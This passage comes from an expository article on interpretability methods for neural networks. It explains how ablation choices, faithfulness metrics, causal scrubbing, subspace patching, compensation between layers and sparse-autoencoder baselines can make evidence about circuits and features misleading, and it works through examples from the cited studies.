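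Other evidence for the circuit doesn't depend on ablation. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

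### Three ways to ablate a head

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first is 5 for every sentence of this kind, and later layers use it as a sign that a name comes next. The second is 2 if the sentence repeats its first name and −2 if it repeats its second name. For the sentence about Mary and John, the head outputs (5, −2).

Zero ablation replaces this output with (0, 0). Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output on a set of reference sentences. Wang and colleagues built their reference sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice. The second number then varies slightly around zero, and the average output is about (5, 0). Resample ablation uses the output from a single reference sentence, which might be (5, 0.7).

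Zero ablation destroys the signal that a name comes next, while the other two methods keep whatever the reference sentences share with the test sentences. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's usual output. They had also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit with other settings. The score was lower under resampling than under mean ablation. This difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads (p = 0.00001), but not when they ablated single connections. The score also fell when they ablated the heads outside the circuit at every token, ignoring the circuit's specification of the tokens at which each head matters. It rose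 when the average used for mean ablation came from more reference sentences, and it was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first.

The largest change came from ablating connections instead of heads. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections, but their test let every retained head pass information to every later one, even through connections outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated each connection outside the circuit, using the specified tokens, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model does. This may be because some of the ablated connections work against that name. Miller and colleagues find the result worrying because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis.

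The circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the full model, a score of 89%. Computing the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first.

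They also found that scores varied widely from sentence to sentence. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers occur when the full model hardly prefers either name, which makes the denominator of the score close to zero. The wide middle range is more serious. It means that the circuit matches the model on average partly because its overshoots on some sentences offset its shortfalls on others.

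The 87% is still correct for the settings used to measure it. It means that the circuit reproduces most of the model's average preference for the right name when a typical signal replaces each missing one. This is a narrower claim than "this circuit performs the task as the model does", and the circuit often matches the model poorly on individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues found similar effects in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. When they ablated connections, its score was much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy under resample ablation was 0%, compared with 33% for guessing. The replacement activations came from a sentence about an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and the score partly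 measured that effect. The researchers who described the sports circuit wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have the full circuit, so the result doesn't refute them.

### A connection that only zero ablation requires

In all these tests the circuit stayed the same and its score changed. A different ablation can also change which connections belong in the circuit. This is hard to show on GPT-2 because nobody knows the right circuit, so Miller and colleagues used models made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer.

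One of these models, X-Proportion, reads a list of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the list y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The model has two layers, but the program uses only the MLP in the first and the attention head in the second. The head also has a direct connection to the input, from which it uses only the position of each character, presumably to leave out characters that come later in the list.

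Under zero ablation, the head loses the positions and the output is wrong, so the direct connection belongs in the circuit. Under resampling, the replacement comes from another list of the same length, such as z, w, w, y, x. The third character is still in third place, so the head receives the same positions, the output doesn't change, and the correct circuit leaves the connection out.

This result differs from the one for the indirect-object circuit, where replacing mean ablation with resampling lowered the score of a fixed set of components. In X-Proportion, replacing zero ablation with resampling reduced the number of connections needed for the task. A low score under resampling therefore doesn't show that the true circuit must be larger, and a small circuit found by resampling may be too small for someone studying how the model tracks positions.

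This difference changed a conclusion about automated circuit discovery. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one connection at a time and dropping it if the model's predictions hardly change. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) compared it with two other methods on X-Proportion and a second compiled model, which reverses a list. All three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but they were scored against the connections that zero ablation requires, and none recovered the circuits fully. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the connections that resampling requires, all three recovered both circuits perfectly.

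The earlier paper's own results are consistent with this, since ACDC also recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zero ablation. ACDC's apparent failure therefore came from a mismatch between the method and the circuits it was scored against. The explanation is less certain for the other two methods, because Miller and colleagues also changed them to rate single connections. The original versions rated components and included every connection between two important ones, so they could not have left out a useless connection between them.

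### Choosing between two circuits

If changing the ablation raised or lowered all scores together, researchers could still use the scores to pick the better of two circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores can be used this way. They made equal-sized variants of published circuits by swapping some connections for others. They computed each variant's faithfulness on 100 prompts, as the similarity between its predictions and the full model's. Then they measured how often the variant gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always under resampling. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the more faithful one did worse on the second measure.

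| Task | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a phrase such as "the war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The second measure was the share of answers that did so. The researchers then repeated the comparison on circuits that four automated methods had actually found for these tasks. Under resampling, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

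The columns for mean and zero ablation are hard to interpret because the second measure uses resampling. As X-Proportion shows, a connection can be essential under zero ablation and useless under resampling. A circuit could therefore rank higher under zero ablation because it includes the connections needed to produce any number at all, and lower under resampling, where the replacement already supplies what those connections provide. The 53.4% shows that the two ablations rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is right.

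The figures under resampling are better evidence, since both measures use the same ablation. Some of these errors are harmless. Among the variants, the circuit that wrongly scored higher was on average only one to four percentage points worse. Geng and colleagues also note that a small change in the predictions can flip an answer that was nearly a tie. Still, a discovery method chooses among many candidates, and a score that misranks one pair in five can easily lead it to a worse circuit.

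Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the altered inputs that the retained components receive during the test. They selected 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the signals from the intact model, and this reversed the wrong preference in 96 of them. Because they chose both the cases and the signals, the result shows that altered inputs can cause misranking, but not how much of it they cause overall.

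### Published circuits against random ones

A faithfulness score also needs a baseline, as a probe's accuracy does. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict tests:

- Equivalence: over many prompts, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other about half the time.
- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to the score of the full model.
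- Minimality: removing any one connection should hurt more than removing a connection that the researchers had added to the circuit at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
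| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled models serve as a positive control, showing that a correct circuit can pass. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, while the induction and documentation circuits come from toy models. The equivalence test is oddly harsh because it counts how often a circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the other half would pass. A pass in the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

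Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, built by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a chosen size. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The induction and documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. This is good evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary, though they are not ideal. They also contain unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit without making them less faithful.

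On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This happened only under resampling, and not under zero ablation. Resampling every activation amounts to running the model on the replacement prompt, which gives a coherent answer to that prompt, while resampling only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

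The choice of random circuits also matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit beat all 100 random sets with the same number of connections. But the researchers drew these connections one by one from the whole model, without requiring them to form paths. In the largest model, ACDC kept about 2.8% of the connections, so a random set of that size would contain a given three-step path about once in 45,000 draws. The circuits were bound to beat sets whose connections mostly don't form complete paths, so the paths that Shi and colleagues used are a much more demanding baseline.

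The same study shows that many different circuits can pass this test. Makou and colleagues divided input tokens into five groups by how common they were and ran the search three times for each group. In the largest model, two circuits for the same group shared on average only 38.5% of the connections found in either. Yet circuits for rare tokens mostly worked on common ones too, and in every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Differences between two circuits are therefore weak evidence that the model uses two mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a similar instability on the indirect-object task. ACDC checks the heads in a layer in the order of their numbers, which is arbitrary, and renumbering them produces a different circuit of about the same quality. Another method, EAP, finds a different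 circuit when only the names in the sentences change.

In Makou and colleagues' experiments, circuit accuracy depended more on the test method than on the circuit. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the connections ACDC had selected. Under resampling, the circuits recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in every model except the smallest. Under mean ablation, circuit accuracy was between 14% and 68%, and under zero ablation it was near chance in the larger models. For the indirect-object circuit, mean ablation had given higher scores than resampling, so neither is always the more lenient test. ACDC had selected these 75 circuits using resampling and seems to have fitted them to that ablation.

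### Testing what the parts do

A faithfulness score tests which components matter, but not what each one does. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests both by resampling activations selectively. The researcher first states which feature of the input each activation carries. The method then replaces each activation with one from another input that has the same value for that feature. For example, if a head only checks whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, replacing its output on "(())" with its output on "()()" shouldn't hurt the model's performance.

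The developers tried this on a small three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They measured performance by the loss, which is high when the model confidently gives a wrong answer, and reported

loss recovered = 1 − (loss after scrubbing − normal loss) / (loss with shuffled answers).

The normal loss was 0.0003, and randomly shuffling the model's answers among the strings gave a loss of 4.30.

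| Claim | Loss after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads check for equal numbers, and one checks that every open parenthesis closes later | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, but the two heads also check that the string begins with an open parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
| A detailed account of how the three heads get this information | 1.22 | 72% |

The broad claims seemed to hold up well, and the detailed one less so. But the developers acknowledged after publication that a constant guess would do better than the detailed account. About 26% of the strings were balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a probability of 26% would have a loss of

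−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.57,

which is less than half of 1.22. On the scale above, this program would recover 87% of the loss. The 88% for the first claim is therefore hardly better than knowing nothing about the string, and only the 93% clearly beats the constant guess. The scale is so generous because its zero point is a model that gives very confident answers to the wrong strings.

The developers still consider the detailed account meaningful. Scrubbing left the model overconfident, and they expected that adjusting its confidence would lower the loss a good deal, though they had not tried it. The model's accuracy gives their view some support, since it was right 82% of the time after the detailed scrubbing, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

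Changing the ablation also once raised the score misleadingly. In a test of the head that checks for later closing, the developers replaced its input at each position with one from another string and recovered 77%. When they split this input into parts and took each part from a different string, they recovered 84%, although the split tested a more specific claim, which should be harder to satisfy. The score rose because mixing several strings diluted the signals that contradicted the hypothesis. The developers rejected the higher figure and suggested letting an adversary choose which parts must come from the same string.

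The other case was induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the model should predict "ley" when "urs" appears again. The standard account involves two heads. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "ley" holds a record that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", the induction head in the second layer finds the position with that record and copies its token, "ley", as the prediction.

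An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position and copies values from the positions that match. On the standard account of induction heads, the query comes only from the current token, the key only from the first-layer head and the value only from the token to be copied. The developers tested this on a two-layer model without MLPs. Giving the induction heads input from an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The developers recovered 90% of this gap when they tested the claim about values, 79% for keys and 51% for queries, but only 35% when they tested all three together.

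The induction heads in this model evidently used more information than the standard account includes. The developers revised the account step by step, letting the other first-layer heads contribute, making the query and key depend on the last three tokens, and allowing for heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. One version recovered 86%, and a less specific one recovered 91%. The standard account therefore describes only one of several routes. These two percentages are probably a little optimistic, since the developers used the same score to decide what to revise.

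## Can an intervention succeed for the wrong reason?

Circuit tests replace or remove whole components, but a model often represents a property as a direction that runs across many units. To test such a direction, researchers use subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can change the output exactly as predicted even when the model does not use that direction to carry the property.

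### A patch that uses the wrong units

Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

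Patching along a direction v of length 1 gives the new hidden values

h′ = h + ((h_source − h) · v) v,

where h comes from the run that receives the patch and h_source from the other run. Suppose the source run has x = 5 and hidden values (5, 0, 5), and the receiving run has x = 1 and hidden values (1, 0, 1). The two differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0), so the patched values are (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5.

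The patch works because it uses the variation in the first unit, which the output ignores, to set the second unit to 2, a value no input produces. Replacing the first unit alone gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and replacing the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Someone who saw only the output would miss this and conclude that the first two units carry x.

MLP layers in transformers can easily contain such directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected. If an earlier component writes a signal to the residual stream and a later one reads it, the hidden units of an MLP between them will usually vary with the signal, even if the MLP plays no part in the task. The MLP's output weights can also write in practically any direction,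 including the one the later component reads. A patch can therefore combine a hidden direction that varies with the signal and one that writes in the direction the later component reads.

### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Four heads in the circuit carry a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use it to determine which name to attend to. The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of "Mary and John" and patched activations from one into the other. If the patch reverses the signal, the model should output the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

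They found the directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. One direction was in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The other was in the residual stream after that layer. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. In the columns on the model's preference, 100% means that its preference for the right name disappeared on average, and a higher figure means that it preferred the wrong one.

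| What the patch replaced | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that can't influence the output. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect in both comparisons. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything after it, so the researchers removed the part that three important later heads can't read.)

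In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) also used an MLP with random weights as a null model, with activations of the same overall size as the real MLP's. They learned a direction in the random MLP, patched along it, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This weakened the model's preference for the right name more than patching along the direction in the real MLP had. The result depends on the MLP's position in the network and is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

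They also tested facts in GPT-2 XL, with 40 pairs such as the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the Colosseum in Rome. For each pair, they learned a direction in one MLP layer and patched along it to make the model give the other landmark's city. This often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, or when they patched the whole MLP activation instead.

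This matters for the fact-editing method ROME, because changing an MLP's output weights for one subject has much the same effect as intervening along one direction in its hidden units. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME edits with such an intervention in layers 20 to 35. Without the direction's disconnected part, the imitation's rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing didn't predict editing success. This explanation is less certain for layers 15 to 18, where tracing effects and editing success peaked in this model.

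### Are these directions illusions?

Several developers of DAS disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the directions reflect how the network actually represents information. Inputs cause activations to vary, and nothing prevents this variation from including dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

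They support this with the toy network. Makelov and colleagues consider the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), faithful. Removing its disconnected part changes it to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The original direction therefore fails the test for illusions.

The faithful direction gives 1.8 only when the remaining direction isn't rescaled, and Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before they patch. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, but in this network it raises the output to 5 and removes the discrepancy. However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 with rescaling. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the faithful direction's 1.8. The test can't separate the two directions in the toy network either way, so the objection holds there, although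 for a somewhat different reason.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as carrying information. Patching along (1, −1, 0) in the toy network gives (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3. One could say that (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) both carry x, with effects of +4 and −4 that cancel in a normal run. On this view, the network computes x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule out such cancellation in any particular MLP. But they find it implausible that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in every MLP between two communicating components, and the result with random weights supports their view. They also concede that the distinction between the three units is artificial, since a different choice of axes would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. In a real transformer, such a change of axes would have to mix the MLP's units with the residual stream.

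The evidence from GPT-2 is also in dispute. The patch flipped 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything, since DAS often reaches about 85% in their own work. They point out that a patch can halve a preference without changing any answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2 small typically has a much stronger preference, favouring the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference (measured in logits) leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for a single component in a circuit where several heads share the work.

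Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiment on facts. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it only had to produce one known answer. Many directions could do that, and Wu and colleagues would not accept such a direction as an explanation. The conference version itself reports that the effect seems strongest when the method overfits a small dataset.

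The two sides agree on where GPT-2 keeps the information about name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patches in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers and patches in the MLP flipped 4%, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of this information. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it answers. The conference version recommends running such searches in the residual stream and checking which components write to the direction found. For the name-order direction, these were the four heads already known to send the signal.

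The toy network therefore overturns the general rule that a successful subspace patch identifies a direction the model uses. Claims based on DAS are narrowed, because an effect on the output isn't enough to show that the model uses a direction in an MLP. The finding of a name-order direction in the residual stream is upheld.

### When later layers make up for an ablation

Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction, by showing little effect for a component that matters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

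For each layer, they measured how much the layer's own output adds, through the residual stream, to the logit of the model's preferred next token, and how much that logit falls under resample ablation of the layer. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because the ablation also deprives later layers of the layer's original output. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller.

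Ablating a layer can understate its contribution because later layers compensate. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, and the late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer contributes 5 points to that logit. If removing it makes a later attention layer add 2 points more and the MLPs subtract 1.5 points less, the logit falls by only 1.5 points, which understates the layer's contribution by 70%.

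That is about the proportion that McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. They call compensation by other attention layers the Hydra effect, but they found that almost all the compensation at layer 23 came from the MLPs, so the name fits the earlier layers better. Compensation was incomplete in every layer after the 13th, so ablating one of these layers usually still has some effect.

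The study of the indirect-object circuit had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small, and its researchers suspected that dropout had taught the network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues say this is disproved because the Chinchilla model also compensates, despite being trained without dropout. That shows only that compensation doesn't require dropout, which may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

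These measurements show that a component with a small ablation effect can still be important. This is a problem for automated circuit discovery in particular, because a search that ranks components by ablation partly measures how the rest of the network reacts. McGrath and colleagues found the effect while working on such a search. A remedy is to compute a component's direct contribution as well, and to look for changes in later layers when the two numbers disagree. The direct contribution isn't enough by itself, because early layers contribute almost nothing directly but matter a great deal through the layers that use their output. The study covers one model and one kind of prompt, and it ablated whole layers, so it doesn't show which heads compensate or why.

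### Training networks without class-selective neurons

Compensation makes it harder to find out what a trained network needs by removing parts of it. Another approach is to train the network without the property being studied. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did this with class-selective neurons in image classifiers, which respond much more strongly to some classes than to others. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to cats and barely respond to trucks. (This selectivity is unrelated to the selectivity of probes.) Researchers often use such neurons to explain how a classifier works, which is reasonable only if the classifier depends on them.

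Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized class selectivity, then compared accuracy on test images:

| Network and images | Change in class selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Rose by more than 2% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Reduced by a factor of 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Reduced nearly to zero | Fell by about 2% |
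| All networks and datasets tested | Increased | Fell significantly |

These networks lost little or no accuracy without class-selective neurons, which overturns the claim that they need them. The evidence is even stronger against the claim that more selectivity makes a better classifier. But the experiment has the same limitation as ROAR, the test that deletes pixels and retrains the network. A network trained under a penalty may solve the task differently from an ordinary one, for instance by spreading information about a class over many units that each respond only weakly to it. An ordinary network may still rely on its selective neurons. The results do support Leavitt and Morcos's more modest conclusion that single neurons should be treated with caution as a guide to how a network functions.

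### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

If one kind of evidence can mislead, researchers might hope that several kinds together are safe. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this hope on attention heads in three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts asked for arithmetic, comparisons of numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. A head had to pass four tests in turn:

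1. Necessity: setting the head's output to zero lowers the probability of the right answer, and does so more for one kind of prompt than for the others.
2. Decodability: a simple probe can read the kind of task from the activations.
3. Reversal: after the ablation, restoring the head's original activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Transfer: moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation changes the answer accordingly.

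For example, if a head selects addition, moving its activation from "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" to "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" should make the model favour 8:00 over 2:00. Quirke compared such transfers with several controls. In the same-computation control, the activation came from a different prompt that asked for the same operation. In the same-answer control, the two prompts had the same answer but asked for different operations. Other controls gave a prompt its own activation back or applied a random change of the same size.

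Clock arithmetic in Qwen is the best illustration. Ablating the five selected heads typically divided the probability of the right answer by about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 for other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head, while restoring them during the answer repaired 6%. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt multiplied the probability of the addition prompt's answer by about 3.4, but the same-computation control multiplied it by about 3.8. Implausible answers also became more likely, so the apparently successful patch had moved general information about the prompt, not the operation.

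These results cover this head and others whose activations mattered mainly while the model read the prompt. The last column gives the change in log-probability of the answer a successful transfer would favour.

| Model and task | Heads | Damage repaired in the prompt | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | Leading head | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | Third head | 100% | +0.001 |
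| Llama, comparisons | Second head | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | Third head | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | Leading head | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Five heads together | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparisons | Leading head | 95% | Controls moved about as much |
| Mistral, comparisons | Five heads together | 83% | Controls moved about as much |

None of them passed the fourth test. This narrows the claim about the Qwen head from saying that it selects addition to saying that clock arithmetic needs something it supplies. Even the narrower claim is vague, because zero ablation also removes constant signals. The results suggest that passing the first three tests doesn't justify saying that a head carries a particular computation.

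The transfer test may be too hard to pass, though. Quirke ran positive controls with function vectors, which are directions computed from worked examples of a task. In Qwen, adding one to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector had no effect. The receiving prompts in the transfer test also explicitly ask for another operation, so a head that did carry the operation might also fail. A tiny network trained on addition and subtraction provides some reassurance that an intervention can override the requested operation. In one of three training runs, intervening on the network's residual stream did so 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs didn't develop an internal state strong enough to test, and none of these experiments tested a single attention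 head in a large model.

Quirke acknowledges this gap and others. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 prompts each, and most of the transfer results for heads have no confidence intervals. The study also did not determine whether MLPs or untested groups of heads carry the operation. The same-computation control is the most useful part of the design, because the Qwen head would have passed without it.

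## Do sparse autoencoder features do better than random ones?

The searches in the previous section each looked for one direction that carries a known property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces tens of thousands of directions without a list of properties to look for. That is too many to test individually by intervention, so researchers judge an SAE mostly by average scores. Those scores support the features only if an SAE with nothing to find, or one with random parts, scores much worse.

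### How an SAE splits up an activation

An SAE takes an activation x and computes

z = f(Mx + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

The encoder matrix M and the function f, which turns most values into zero, determine how active each feature is. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activity in z, and b and c are learned offsets. Training minimizes the average of

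‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ|zⱼ|,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and λ is the price of activity. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can write x as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the total activity is 7 in one case and 5 in the other, so training favours the single feature.

Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the k most active features for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

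Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined four scores that researchers use as evidence that an SAE has found real features:

- Explained variance is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. An error of 1.5 and a variance of 10 give 0.85.
- For automated interpretability, a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description. Using only the description, a second model predicts which of 100 other texts activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.
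- For sparse probing, the researcher picks the feature whose activity differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, and trains a probe on that feature alone. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- For causal editing, the researcher replaces some of the features active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended change happens and how often everything else stays the same.

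### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already recomputed its interpretability scores on randomly selected fragments, because a feature may look easier to interpret on the texts that activate it most. This check does not show whether an untrained network would score as well.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on each model and on three random versions of it. The first had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained token vectors. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector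 with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

The study scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE using a form of automated interpretability in which a language model judges whether the words marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower, so whether the scores separate trained from random networks depends on model size. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found that interpretability scores separated the two.

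The score was just as insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried an SAE with only two features per dimension and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one, but its interpretability score was similar.

A likely reason is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from any given sentence. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of equally few directions with the same coefficients z. Features for single words can therefore remain detectable after random layers, as they did with the probes on random networks. For example, the random Pythia models have features for "papers", "Fest" and "tasks", which a language model can easily describe.

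To find out whether the trained models had anything the random ones lacked, the researchers used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but it tended to be lower in the random ones and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

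The researchers call this measure preliminary, and a feature that responds to many words isn't necessarily abstract. Still, it changes how to read the interpretability score. A high average shows that a language model can describe when the features are active, which is easy if many of them respond to single words.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by combining about 20 of them. They gave every SAE 3,200 features and set it to use about 20 at a time, matching the data. They compared each true direction with the closest SAE direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones.

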